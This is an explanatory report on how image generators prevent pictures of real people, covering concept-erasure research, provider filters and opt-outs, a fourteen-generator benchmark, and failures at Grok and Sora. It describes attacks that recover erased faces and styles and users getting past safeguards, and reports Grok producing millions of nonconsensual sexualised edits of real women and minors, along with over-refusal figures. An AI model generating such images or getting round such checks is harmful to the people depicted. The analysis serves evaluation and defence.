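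This measure counts a picture with no face as a success, so a model that drew a brick wall whenever it was asked for Elon Musk would get a perfect erasure score. *TEA* (2026), which presents another erasure method, therefore also reports the share of pictures in which the detector finds any face. When the researchers erased one, five or ten celebrities, this share stayed at or above 96.8% with TEA and above 98% with two older methods, GLoCE and UCE. All three methods were evidently replacing the person, not just deleting the face.

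A detector may also fail to name someone whom people would recognise. *Z-Erase* (2026) criticises earlier research for relying only on such detectors, and adds ratings by human viewers. Human ratings matter particularly for faces that viewers know well. A celebrity detector cannot check whether a model has erased a private person whom the detector was never trained to name, so the developer would need to compare the model's images with photos of that person.

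### What happens to similar faces

An image model uses much of the same information to draw everyone, so removing one person can easily change others. In one video test in *EraseSAE* (2026), a method called VideoEraser was the most successful of those compared at removing Donald Trump, whom a detector then recognised in 3% of clips. But the detector then recognised the other celebrities in the test only 52.1% of the time.

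*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) tried to reduce the damage by separating what is specific to a person from what all faces share. The table shows how much erasing Bruce Lee changed pictures of four other people, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ. Lower values mean less damage.

| Person who should stay the same | Older method (AdaVD) | New method (CARE) |
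|---|---|---|
| Marilyn Monroe | 6.68 | 3.29 |
| Melania Trump | 5.08 | 4.37 |
| Anne Hathaway | 6.39 | 5.07 |
| Tom Cruise | 13.11 | 5.89 |

When the older method erased Bruce Lee, images of Tom Cruise, the only other man in the group, changed about twice as much as those of any of the other three people. Erasure may do the most damage to faces that resemble the erased one, though four people are far too few to be sure. The new method did less damage to all four and erased Bruce Lee slightly more thoroughly.

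Removing one person from a picture that also shows someone else is even harder. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested this with prompts that paired Anna Kendrick, Elon Musk or Bill Clinton with a celebrity who should stay. Most existing methods either changed the whole picture or failed to remove the target. The paper's own method better balanced removing the target with preserving the rest of the picture, but a provider that used one of the existing methods to erase Elon Musk might also have spoiled pictures of people next to him.

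### Why the face can outlast the name

Most erasure methods start from a person's name, but a prompt can also describe someone without naming them. Pham and colleagues point out that "the first Black U.S. president" describes Barack Obama, so a model trained to change only its response to his name may still draw his face from that description. They found that a model could often draw the intended subject even after they added noise to the numerical encoding of the prompt, so slightly different wording may also produce the subject.

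One solution is to erase the name in many contexts, for example by training on "Barack Obama waving" and not just "Barack Obama". This improved one measure of celebrity erasure, the GPT-score, by roughly 50%. It also did less damage to related subjects and made three kinds of attack less effective. But training on more prompts can't cover every description of a famous person.

A more basic problem is that the model may still be able to draw the face when the prompt doesn't mention it. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an attack called TINA+, which uses no text. The attacker takes an existing picture and runs the generation process backwards to find noise from which the model could rebuild it. The model then generates a picture from that noise with an empty prompt. The table shows how often the erased style came back in the paper's test on Van Gogh's painting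 style.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Strongest of six text-based attacks | TINA+, no text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, nothing erased | 76% | 96% | 76% |
| MACE | 4% | 56% | 72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 44% | 68% |
| STEREO | 0% | 4% | 46% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% |

STEREO withstood nearly all the text-based attacks, but the style came back in almost half of the pictures made without a text prompt. The older methods had mostly cut the link between the words and the style, so the model could still paint in that style.

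The attack starts from a picture that already shows the erased subject. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes this type of test, notes that the noise found by running the process backwards still contains information about the subject. Some of the recovered pictures may therefore come more from the attacker's starting image than from anything left in the model. The test is still relevant to a likeness policy, because image editing tools often work this way and users do start from photos of real people.

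Xiang and colleagues try to remove the visual ability itself. For Taylor Swift, they replaced her face in 50 pictures with synthetic ones, keeping the pose, expression and lighting. They then added noise to the originals and trained the model to turn them into the edited versions, both with the original prompt and with no prompt. Afterwards, none of seven attacks, including TINA+, got the model to draw her in more than 8% of attempts, as judged by the GIPHY detector. This is a strong result for one very famous person in an old model, but it doesn't show that a developer could do the same for thousands of people without damaging other faces.

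Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, looked for traces of erased concepts inside the model. They recorded how the original model's internal activity changed when a prompt named a subject, then added part of this change to the erased model as it generated pictures. Across five erasure methods, bicycles came back in 81% to 100% of the pictures, but Pikachu came back in at most 25% and Monet's style never did. The researchers did not test real people's faces, and the results vary so widely that it is risky to guess how faces would behave. They also acknowledge that the added activity comes from the original model, so it may supply some of the missing information.

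There is strong evidence that a model can still reproduce painting styles and some objects after their names have been erased from it, but the evidence for faces is thinner. A provider shouldn't assume that a model can't draw a person just because ordinary prompts no longer produce their likeness.

Even after complete erasure, someone could teach the model the face again. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little fine-tuning restored erased subjects, and *TEA* acknowledges that its main tests don't cover attackers with full access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access and can train a new add-on from ordinary photos. Erasure is more useful on a provider's own servers, where users can't change the model. There it can reduce how many celebrity likenesses get past a name filter, but the provider still has to check reference images, because an uploaded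 photo can supply the face that the developer removed.

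## How do deployed image generators check for real people?

Providers combine these methods differently, depending on what their likeness policies forbid. OpenAI mainly looks for harmful pictures of real people, Google has filters for celebrities, and ByteDance asks for verification when an uploaded face seems to belong to a real person.

### One request through OpenAI's checks

If a user uploads a photo of a colleague to ChatGPT Images 2.5 and asks for a picture of him being arrested, a language model screens the request first. A safety monitor then checks the text and the photo. OpenAI also analyses the two together to catch malicious edits, because the photo may be harmless on its own. Finally, the monitor checks the finished picture. A block at any point ends the request.

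OpenAI allows some pictures of real people, but its policy bans political, sexual and otherwise sensitive deepfakes, and it lists "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among the things it tries to prevent. So the monitor mostly has to decide whether a picture would be harmful if the person in it is real, which it can often do without knowing who the person is. For example, if the upload shows a realistic face and the request mentions an arrest, the colleague's name adds little information.

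This is an advantage for private people, who are not in any gallery. But it is less effective against a fake that looks harmless, such as a picture of the colleague cheerfully holding a product he has never used. He may object strongly to the picture, but the monitor is unlikely to flag it because little in the prompt or the image looks suspicious.

OpenAI's 2026 system cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't say whether the company compares faces with a gallery. The monitor may recognise some famous people from its training, as other multimodal models do, but OpenAI doesn't report how well.

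### How much each layer catches

The older of the two cards, OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, shows how much the checks overlap. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce rule-breaking images, on any subject from violence to sex, and generated 3,112 images from them. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and its consensus was that 685 (22.0%) broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out which of these 685 its prompt check and its image check would have caught.

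| Result for the 685 violating images | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks caught it | 469 | 68.5% |
| Only the image check caught it | 129 | 18.8% |
| Only the prompt check caught it | 60 | 8.8% |
| Neither caught it | 27 | 3.9% |

The image check caught 598 of the 685 images, and the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 that the image check missed. That is 69%, not far below the 77% that the prompt check caught of all 685. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, about 20 images would have passed both, compared with the actual 27, so the prompt check helped almost as much as an independent check of the same accuracy would have.

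Something similar may be true of likenesses, since a name in a prompt and a face in a picture are different kinds of evidence. But OpenAI doesn't break these figures down by subject, so the figures can't confirm it.

OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of the prompts had a safe result. That figure includes 2,427 images that didn't break the rules, so the 3.9% of violating images that got through is the better measure of the checks.

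Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which can search the web and plan a picture before drawing it. It broke the rules in only 464 of 6,944 images (6.7%), because OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. However, the checks missed 58 of these 464 (12.5%), perhaps because the model had already avoided the obvious violations and those that remained were subtler. In both modes, slightly less than 1% of prompts led to an undetected violation.

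The card doesn't report how often this protection blocks acceptable requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) does report this for an earlier generator, using conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the safeguards. When only the image system's own checks were active, 4.5% of the tests ended in a violation, and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse requests, violations fell to 2.9% but wrong refusals rose to 14.4%. On prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, wrong refusals stayed below 1% either way. These figures cover every kind of rule, not just those about real people.

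### Where likeness appears in the latest results

In September 2026, OpenAI reported results for Sunburst and Flare, the two models behind Images 2.5. It again used prompts designed to produce forbidden images, but this time sorted the results by subject. The table shows how often a violating image would have reached the user.

| Subject | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
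| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |

The new models did better in most of these rows, but none of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI counts fabricated depictions of real people under "Other", together with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to trick the safeguards and requests based on images.

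Sunburst's 1.64% failure rate for "Other" therefore provides very little information about likeness. Suppose that a fifth of the prompts in this category asked for fake pictures of real people. The failure rate for those prompts could be anywhere from zero, if none of the failures were among them, to 8.2%, if all of them were. Some fakes of real people may also be counted in the sexual or political rows, because a sexual deepfake breaks more than one rule.

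The figures from the two cards aren't directly comparable either, because OpenAI changed how it measured the results. In April, about 0.9% of the test prompts for Images 2.0 in its standard mode led to an undetected violation, while the September card gives 1.64% for the same product. In April, OpenAI generated the images anyway and measured how many violations its checks would have caught. In September, it counted every blocked test prompt as a prevented unsafe image, apparently even if the image would have been harmless.

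### From a ban on public figures to an opt-out

OpenAI's earlier policy was stricter and easier to test. OpenAI tried to stop DALL·E 3 from depicting public figures at all, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). ChatGPT refused some requests, and a blocklist stopped others that named certain people. ChatGPT also rewrote prompts to remove famous names, replacing Kim Jong-un with "a political leader" and LeBron James with "a professional basketball player". Finally, a classifier checked the finished image for public figures.

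The last check was necessary because an early version sometimes drew public figures whom nobody had named, for example when asked for "a famous pop-star". In a trial with more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images contained a public figure. Outside testers also found that they could get images of a particular person by using words associated with that person, which a list of names can't prevent.

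OpenAI tested the finished system with 500 prompts, written by GPT-4, that asked for public figures. It found public figures in none of the resulting images, compared with 2.5% for the early version. With 500 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. OpenAI labelled the images using a face detector, GPT-4 to name the faces, and people to review the labels, so a face that GPT-4 didn't recognise might have gone uncounted.

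OpenAI also tried 500 prompts from the trial that were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them and the image system refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% produced images without one. The checks worked well, but they blocked almost two thirds of the prompts, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of the blocked prompts had a legitimate purpose.

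In March 2025, OpenAI dropped the general ban when it added image generation to GPT-4o. Users could ask for adult public figures by name, under the same rules that applied to edits of realistic photos of people. OpenAI still tried to block realistic images of public figures who were minors, as well as sexual, hateful and certain violent images. Public figures could opt out of being depicted.

Joanne Jang, who then led model behaviour at OpenAI, defended replacing the ban on public figures with an opt-out list in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. The ban had required OpenAI's staff to judge who was important enough to count as a public figure. Jang argued that an opt-out list lets anyone the models can depict "decide for themselves". OpenAI also wanted to allow educational, historical, satirical and political pictures, which the ban had prevented.

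The argument for allowing satire is strong, because politicians could veto pictures that mock them if their consent were required. But under an opt-out, people who have never heard of the list are treated as if they had agreed. By the time an actor finds out about it, thousands of pictures of him may exist. OpenAI's remaining rules protect him from the worst of these, but not from an ordinary fake advertisement, unless another policy covers it.

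### What an opt-out has to recognise

To honour an opt-out, the provider needs to recognise when a request or a picture involves the person who opted out. OpenAI doesn't explain how it does this, and its 2026 cards don't mention the opt-out.

The simplest method is a list of blocked names. If an actress opts out, the service can refuse any prompt that contains her name or a common misspelling of it. This requires no photo of her and no face recognition. However, it would block prompts about other people who share her name, and it would miss prompts that describe her by her best-known role or that come with an uploaded photo of her and an instruction like "make her ride a horse".

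The service has to recognise her face to catch these cases. It could train a classifier on pictures of her, or store an embedding of her face and compare it with uploads and finished images. The list of people who have opted out would probably be much shorter than a list of all celebrities, so the service would block fewer images by mistake. If the list had 1,000 people and the false match rate were one in a million, about 0.1% of invented faces would match someone by chance.

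Private people need the face comparison even more, because the danger to them comes from uploaded photos rather than their names. OpenAI's addendum offers the opt-out only to public figures, but Jang describes it as open to anyone the models can depict. That could mean everyone, since the models accept reference images, and a name list would then not protect most of the people it was meant for.

### Google's filters for people and celebrities

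Google gives developers who build on its image models more control over which people they can depict. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes a filter that looks for photorealistic depictions of celebrities. The filter has separate error codes for prompts and finished images, so developers can tell which was blocked. A blocked prompt produces an error message. If the filter blocks only some of the finished images, the developer receives the rest, with reasons for the missing ones only if they asked for them.

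Another filter detects any person or face in the output. Developers can use it when their product doesn't need to show people, such as one that makes pictures of furniture. It doesn't have to identify anyone, so it can protect private people as well as celebrities, but it also blocks every invented character.

Google's image models in the Gemini family work similarly. The model may refuse a request and reply in text, or a separate filter may block the prompt or the image. Google Cloud lists the same celebrity codes for these models as for Imagen. But Google's reference page for image settings on Vertex AI, its developer platform, lists a separate option for "prominent people", which allows them by default. The page doesn't explain how this option interacts with the celebrity filter.

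The rule for Veo, Google's video generator, is stricter. Google Cloud says that Veo rejects requests for photorealistic depictions of prominent people, and it mentions an allowlist of projects that may use the feature. One sample error message is for a rejected uploaded image and includes a celebrity code, so the filter evidently checks reference images as well as prompts. The allowlist gives Google a way to admit customers who have a contract with a celebrity, and Xerost's project might have needed such access.

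In these documents, Google doesn't say who counts as a celebrity or how the celebrity filter recognises one. The filter might match faces against a gallery, or use a classifier or a multimodal model. Someone with a moderate following could be prominent enough to attract fakes but not to be covered by the filter. The filter doesn't cover private people.

The filter applies only to photorealistic pictures, so it also allows cartoons and paintings of celebrities. These are useful for satire and less likely to deceive anyone, but a policy that requires consent for every likeness would have to cover them too.

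### Sorting uploads by whether the face looks real

A provider that can't recognise private people can instead apply a rule to every realistic face. When OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video model, for example, it restricted uploads of images featuring any photorealistic person, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*.

As part of its child safety work on GPT-4o image generation, OpenAI built a classifier that sorts uploaded images into three groups: those with no photorealistic person, those with a photorealistic adult and those with a photorealistic child. In a test on almost 4,000 images, it found 99% of those that showed a photorealistic person, but 9.5% of the images it labelled as showing one did not. It correctly identified only 77.6% of the adults as adults, partly because OpenAI had tuned it to label borderline cases as children.

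Judging whether a face looks realistic is evidently much easier than judging whether it belongs to a real person. But a ban on realistic faces also blocks invented ones by design.

ByteDance's current system for Seedance 2.0 tries to avoid such false blocks by separating invented people from real ones. According to ComfyUI, users can upload a "virtual portrait", an AI-generated picture of someone who doesn't exist, without verification. For a real person, ByteDance requires a liveness check. Its server classifies the uploaded image and returns an error if it identifies "protected content", a term that ComfyUI doesn't define.

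This is less strict than the rule ByteDance adopted in February 2026, when it stopped accepting "real-human-like" photos altogether. However, it requires the server to distinguish photographs from generated portraits, which detectors often get wrong. If the server misclassifies a photograph as generated, the image skips verification. The opposite error leaves the user with a liveness check that nobody can pass, because the person in the portrait doesn't exist.

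Even if a system could always tell photos from generated images, a user might still be able to upload a generated picture of a colleague as a virtual portrait. APIYI, which resells access to Seedance, tells customers that only photos of real people count as real human faces. If this accurately describes ByteDance's rule, the colleague's portrait wouldn't need verification. The "protected content" check might stop a generated portrait of a celebrity, but it could hardly recognise the colleague.

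The same model can also have different rules in different products. CapCut, ByteDance's video editing service, announced in *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) that users initially couldn't make videos from images or videos containing real faces. That applied even to a user's own face, since the announcement mentions no verification. In July, CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026) introduced a newer model with a policy against unauthorised use of likeness, which CapCut enforces by blocking prompts, moderating content and acting on user reports. The July announcement doesn't mention real faces in uploads, so it is unclear whether the earlier restriction applies to the new model.

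CapCut also puts an invisible watermark in its videos. If ByteDance checked uploads for its own watermarks, it could recognise its own generated pictures much more reliably than a detector could.

### A test of fourteen generators

Companies publish little about these checks, so outside tests are valuable. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested fourteen image generators for Sony AI in March 2026. Three were open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves, and eleven were commercial services. The test covered celebrities, fictional characters and company logos.

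The researchers created nine prompts for each of 201 subjects, or 1,809 in all, including 414 about 46 celebrities. Three prompts per subject included the subject's name, as in "A depiction of Daniel Craig (real-life celebrity - Actor)", and two of these added a description. The other six only described the subject's appearance. One of Craig's described a tall, lean actor with short, dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jawline. The researchers generated the descriptions with Llama 3.1, a small language model.

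Each generator received every prompt and made two images unless it refused. The researchers counted a refusal when the service returned an error code for forbidden content. They then gave the images, without the prompt or the name, to Qwen3-VL, a multimodal model, and asked whether each one contained a recognisable celebrity, character or logo.

None of the open-weight models refused any prompts. All eleven commercial services refused some, from about 1% for Stability AI's models to 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2. Two Amazon models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80% of the prompts that named a subject. Most of the ones they accepted asked for logos, so these three services refused nearly every prompt that named a celebrity.

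Generators were much less likely to refuse prompts that described a subject instead of naming it. Across all subjects and generators, 7% to 8% of these prompts were refused, and 27% to 28% produced something recognisable, compared with about half of the prompts that named the subject. The next table gives the results for celebrities who were described but not named, averaged over the three kinds of description.

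| Generator | All prompts refused | Described celebrities refused | Described celebrities recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 50% | 27% | 4% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 37% | 3% | 4% |
| Gen-4 Image (Runway) | 31% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16% | 5% | 14% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 11% | 8% | 2% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 11% | 26% | 12% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 6% | 2% | 9% |
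| Imagen 4 (Google) | 5% | 0% | 17% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (Stability AI) | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (open-weight) | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Flux.1-dev (open-weight) | 0% | 0% | 2% |

A low figure in the last column doesn't necessarily mean a model has good safeguards. Flux refused nothing and still produced a recognisable celebrity for only 2% of the descriptions. Hoag and colleagues note that many of the descriptions were rather generic, and thousands of men would fit the one for Daniel Craig. Some developers may also have removed celebrities from their training data or altered the faces their models produce. A user who wanted Craig would probably mention James Bond, so these figures may understate what a determined user can get without naming anyone.

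The difference between OpenAI's two models fits the company's change of policy. OpenAI tried to keep all public figures out of DALL·E 3, but GPT Image 1 dates from a later period, when the company allowed them. A recognisable picture of Craig therefore isn't always a failure. The benchmark measures whether a generator can produce a likeness, not whether the likeness breaks the provider's rules.

Nano Banana's results are harder to interpret. It had no error code for forbidden content, so the researchers counted "unknown" errors as refusals. The other services' error codes also didn't show which check had blocked a request, or whether the celebrity or something else had triggered it. Prompts that included a name may have been refused more often than ordinary prompts, because they also labelled the subject as, for example, a "real-life celebrity".

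### How far to trust the automatic judge

The judge was the best of the 14 multimodal models that Hoag and colleagues tried, but it was only moderately accurate. It gave the right answer for 67.7% of 14,809 human-labelled images. Its F1 score, which combines the share of actual cases it found with the share of its positive answers that were correct, was 71.3%. These two figures imply that it recognised about 86% of the images that contained the subject and wrongly flagged about 48% of the others.

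Some of these false alarms may have been correct. The human labels recorded whether an image contained one particular subject, while the judge had to detect any celebrity, character or logo. If a search for one actor returned a photo of another, the judge would be right to flag it even though the label would be negative.

False alarms also seem to be much less of a problem with the described celebrities. If the judge had wrongly flagged half of those portraits, no generator could have scored as low as 2%. Missed likenesses are a greater concern, because the judge can only name people it knows and earlier tests found that open multimodal models are poor at matching faces. The researchers warn that the judge probably recognises famous subjects more easily. This could partly explain why more popular subjects were recognisable 1.7 times as often as less popular ones, although generators refused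 them only 1.2 times as often.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 to choose the subjects, and it had information about even the less popular ones, so nobody in the test was a private person. The prompts contained only text. The benchmark is good evidence that many services block famous names more reliably than descriptions, but it doesn't test what happens when a user uploads a photo of someone the service has no information about.

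## When have these checks failed?

The largest known failure involved photographs of ordinary people. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X had Grok, a chatbot from X's sister company xAI, undress women in photos, some of which the women had posted themselves. In other cases a service failed to block a famous actor, or refused a character that a user had made up. Better software might prevent some of these errors, but it would not have helped where the service had strong reason to think a person was real and made the picture anyway.

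### Grok's edits of real photographs

xAI built up the feature in stages, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the report of an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses. xAI gave Grok's public account on X an image generator in March 2025 and let it edit pictures about a month later. In July, it introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, that was better at keeping the face from the original photo. On December 23 and 24, it rolled out an "Edit Image" button for pictures on X, including other users' pictures. By December 28, both companies knew that people were using Grok to make sexual images without consent.

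Anyone could reply to a photo on X, tag Grok's account and ask for a change, and the account would post the edited picture in the same thread. Use rose sharply on December 31, when Elon Musk, the head of xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between then and January 8, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

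To estimate how many of the images were sexual, New York Times journalists ran 525,000 of them through one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample and used a broader definition that included men, children and anyone in underwear or swimwear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) counted people in "minimal attire". A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin, whose work The Guardian reported, looked at what users had asked for.

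| Analysis | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 images, January 1–7 | At least 41% were probably sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 20,000 images, December 29 to January 8 | 65% were sexualised |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images, December 25 to January 1 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Trinity College researcher | About 500 posts | Nearly three quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors |

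The New York Times puts the total number of sexualised Grok images at 1.8 million or more, and CCDH puts it at about three million. CCDH's sample had 12,995 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, so the sampling error in its overall percentage is small. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on 101 pictures. Sampling error alone puts the range at roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the software may also have misjudged some people's ages.

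None of the image counts measures consent. Some users edited pictures of themselves, as Musk did, and some of the people pictured may have been invented. The Trinity College sample is better evidence about consent because it covers the requests, but it is small and its share may not hold for all 4.4 million images. Even if only a tenth of the New York Times's 1.8 million images showed real women who hadn't agreed, that would be 180,000 pictures in nine days. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues.

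### What changed after X's new rules

On January 8, X limited image generation through Grok's account to users who paid for premium features. xAI says that on the same day it also stopped the account from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. On January 14, X announced that the account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying users, DW reported.

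These measures clearly changed what Grok posted in public. AI Forensics found that the share of images with people in minimal attire had dropped from 53% to about 10% by January 13–14. It isn't possible to tell how much of the drop came from the paywall and how much from the new filter. Conger and colleagues found that after the announcement the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in other close-fitting clothes. Some of the earlier pictures in CCDH's sample were still online on January 15, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

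The private versions of Grok, on its own app and website, are harder to assess. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had extended the same block to these versions on January 14, but Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that the restrictions did not cover them. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a think tank's analysis of user-generated Grok content from mid-January. The think tank found that an overwhelming majority of the content it examined showed nudity or sexual activity. Nudity alone doesn't break a likeness policy, since the people shown may be invented or may have consented.

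A Reuters test is more informative because the reporters knew who was in the photos. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, nine reporters in the US and the UK uploaded photos of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked Grok to show the person in sexual or humiliating poses. They made up stories in which the person was a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not consented. They didn't ask for full nudity or sex acts.

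Between January 14 and 16, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those cases, the reporters had also warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. On January 27 and 28, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%). With so few prompts, this drop could be due to chance.

Grok produced no sexualised image in 24 of the 98 attempts, but it returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven. In other cases it returned an error or nothing, or generated an image of a different person who appeared to be AI-generated. xAI did not answer Reuters's detailed questions and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

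ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all the identical or nearly identical prompts that Reuters tried on them. So a general-purpose chatbot can refuse such edits without knowing who is in the photo. But the reporters made it easy to refuse by stating that the person hadn't agreed. Someone who wants to humiliate a colleague has no reason to mention that, and the test doesn't show how often the three chatbots would have refused if the reporters had left it out.

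### When the service knows the person is real

Better face recognition would have done almost nothing for the people in these photos, because many seem to have been ordinary X users, who are probably not in any face-recognition gallery. Their names also weren't needed to tell that they were real. A photo that someone has posted of herself on a social network nearly always shows a real person, and Reuters's reporters had said outright that their photos did.

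X and xAI didn't check for consent. They told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they had no process for obtaining it and that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. xAI's rules did ban pornographic depictions of a person's likeness, and it had filters on prompts and outputs, including some for words such as "child". But in its privacy assessment, xAI had rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk. It hadn't separately assessed the public account, where most of the trouble occurred, because it saw the account as another way to reach existing features.

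The regulator accepts that verifying consent may be impractical on a general-purpose social network, but concludes that the companies should in that case have blocked sexualised deepfakes effectively before launch. This argument is sound, because blocking them requires much less information than verifying consent. The service only has to detect that an upload shows a realistic person and that the requested edit is sexual. OpenAI's upload classifier found 99% of images with a photorealistic person, and the edits in question were usually plainly sexual. Blocking such edits would also stop adults from making sexual pictures of themselves, but that seems a minor drawback.

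The companies' later figures give little evidence of whether the problem has gone away. In March 2026, X told the regulator that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but did not make clear what the total had been. By March 6, it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to count harmful deepfakes made on its own app and website, where users generate pictures in private and other people may never see them to report them.

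In June, the regulator published its finding that both companies had broken the law. It had recommended that they suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to annual outside audits and quarterly reports with statistics. xAI also said it had become better at detecting requests to remove or alter clothing and had stopped non-paying users from generating images in part of its service. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on January 12, and it was still running in October without a finding.

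Face recognition could also have helped find the sexualised deepfakes of famous women that journalists reported on Grok in June 2026. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation by the magazine WIRED, after which the material came down. A company can easily include famous women in a gallery of known faces, and it can search pictures stored on its own servers without making a user wait. Because a match would only send a sexual picture to a human reviewer, the company could set a low match threshold.

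Recognition may also matter in a case brought by Jess Asato, a British Labour MP who had campaigned against AI-generated pornography. She alleges that Grok made sexualised images and an abusive video of her without her consent. Stanciuc (2026) reported in July that Asato wanted a court order for permanent safeguards, in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. She also wants xAI to delete the images and prevent Grok from generating more, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026).

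xAI could largely comply without knowing what Asato looks like if it blocked sexual edits of every realistic person. To block only pictures of her, it would have to store a copy of her face and compare it with uploads and outputs. That would be feasible for one politician whose photo is easy to find, but every other woman would have to bring her own case.

### Bryan Cranston in Sora

OpenAI's Sora had a stricter policy for living people. When the app launched on September 30, 2025, users could register their faces through a feature then called "cameos" and decide who could use them. OpenAI said Sora tried to block videos of politicians and celebrities. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Everything is fake on Silicon Valley’s hottest new social network*, which draws on tests by the Washington Post, reports that some users got past these protections within 24 hours and that Sora made fake videos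 of real people dressed as Nazi generals.

The actor Bryan Cranston found that Sora could produce his face and voice, and told the US actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. In a joint statement on October 20 (SAG-AFTRA, 2025), the union, OpenAI, Cranston and several talent agencies said Sora had done so in some videos without his consent or any payment. OpenAI's policy had required people to opt in from the start. The company expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

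Unlike with Grok, the policy was clear and the system failed to apply it. Cranston is a famous actor with many photos online, so checking finished videos against a gallery of celebrities should have caught clear shots of his face. OpenAI had used a classifier for public figures on DALL·E 3's output two years earlier. Catching an imitation of his voice would need a similar system for voice recordings.

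Cranston was also unusually well placed to get a response. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that alarm had spread across Hollywood. He also had a union and agents to negotiate for him. A private person might never learn that a video of them existed.

### Martin Luther King Jr. and the dead

OpenAI let Sora 2 users make videos of dead public figures without permission, and some made disrespectful and racist clips of Martin Luther King Jr. On October 16, 2025, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company was pausing depictions of him while it improved its safeguards for historical figures. OpenAI acted only after the estate asked it to, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*.

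Sora's policy allowed videos of Martin Luther King Jr. until OpenAI paused them, so even a perfect face recogniser would have made no difference before then. Face recognition became useful only after the pause, when Sora had to keep his face out of its videos.

Munshi (2025) notes in *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* that other historical figures stayed available, although users had also made controversial videos of the actor Robin Williams and the physicist Stephen Hawking. OpenAI defended this by citing "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures". It also said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how their likeness is used, and that other estates could ask it to stop the depictions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025).

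These two principles conflict whenever a family objects to a video that a historian or satirist has good reason to make. OpenAI's compromise favors free speech until an estate complains, and then favors the estate. Families therefore have to find the videos themselves, and once an estate opts out, the block also stops harmless uses, such as a teacher's video about the civil rights movement. The AI ethicist Olivia Gambelin, whom Munshi quotes, argues that OpenAI should have had restrictions from the start. For King, a rule against making real people say racist things would have stopped the worst clips and allowed the teacher's video, though Sora would have had to check what is said in a clip as well as who appears in it.

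### Consent that covered too much

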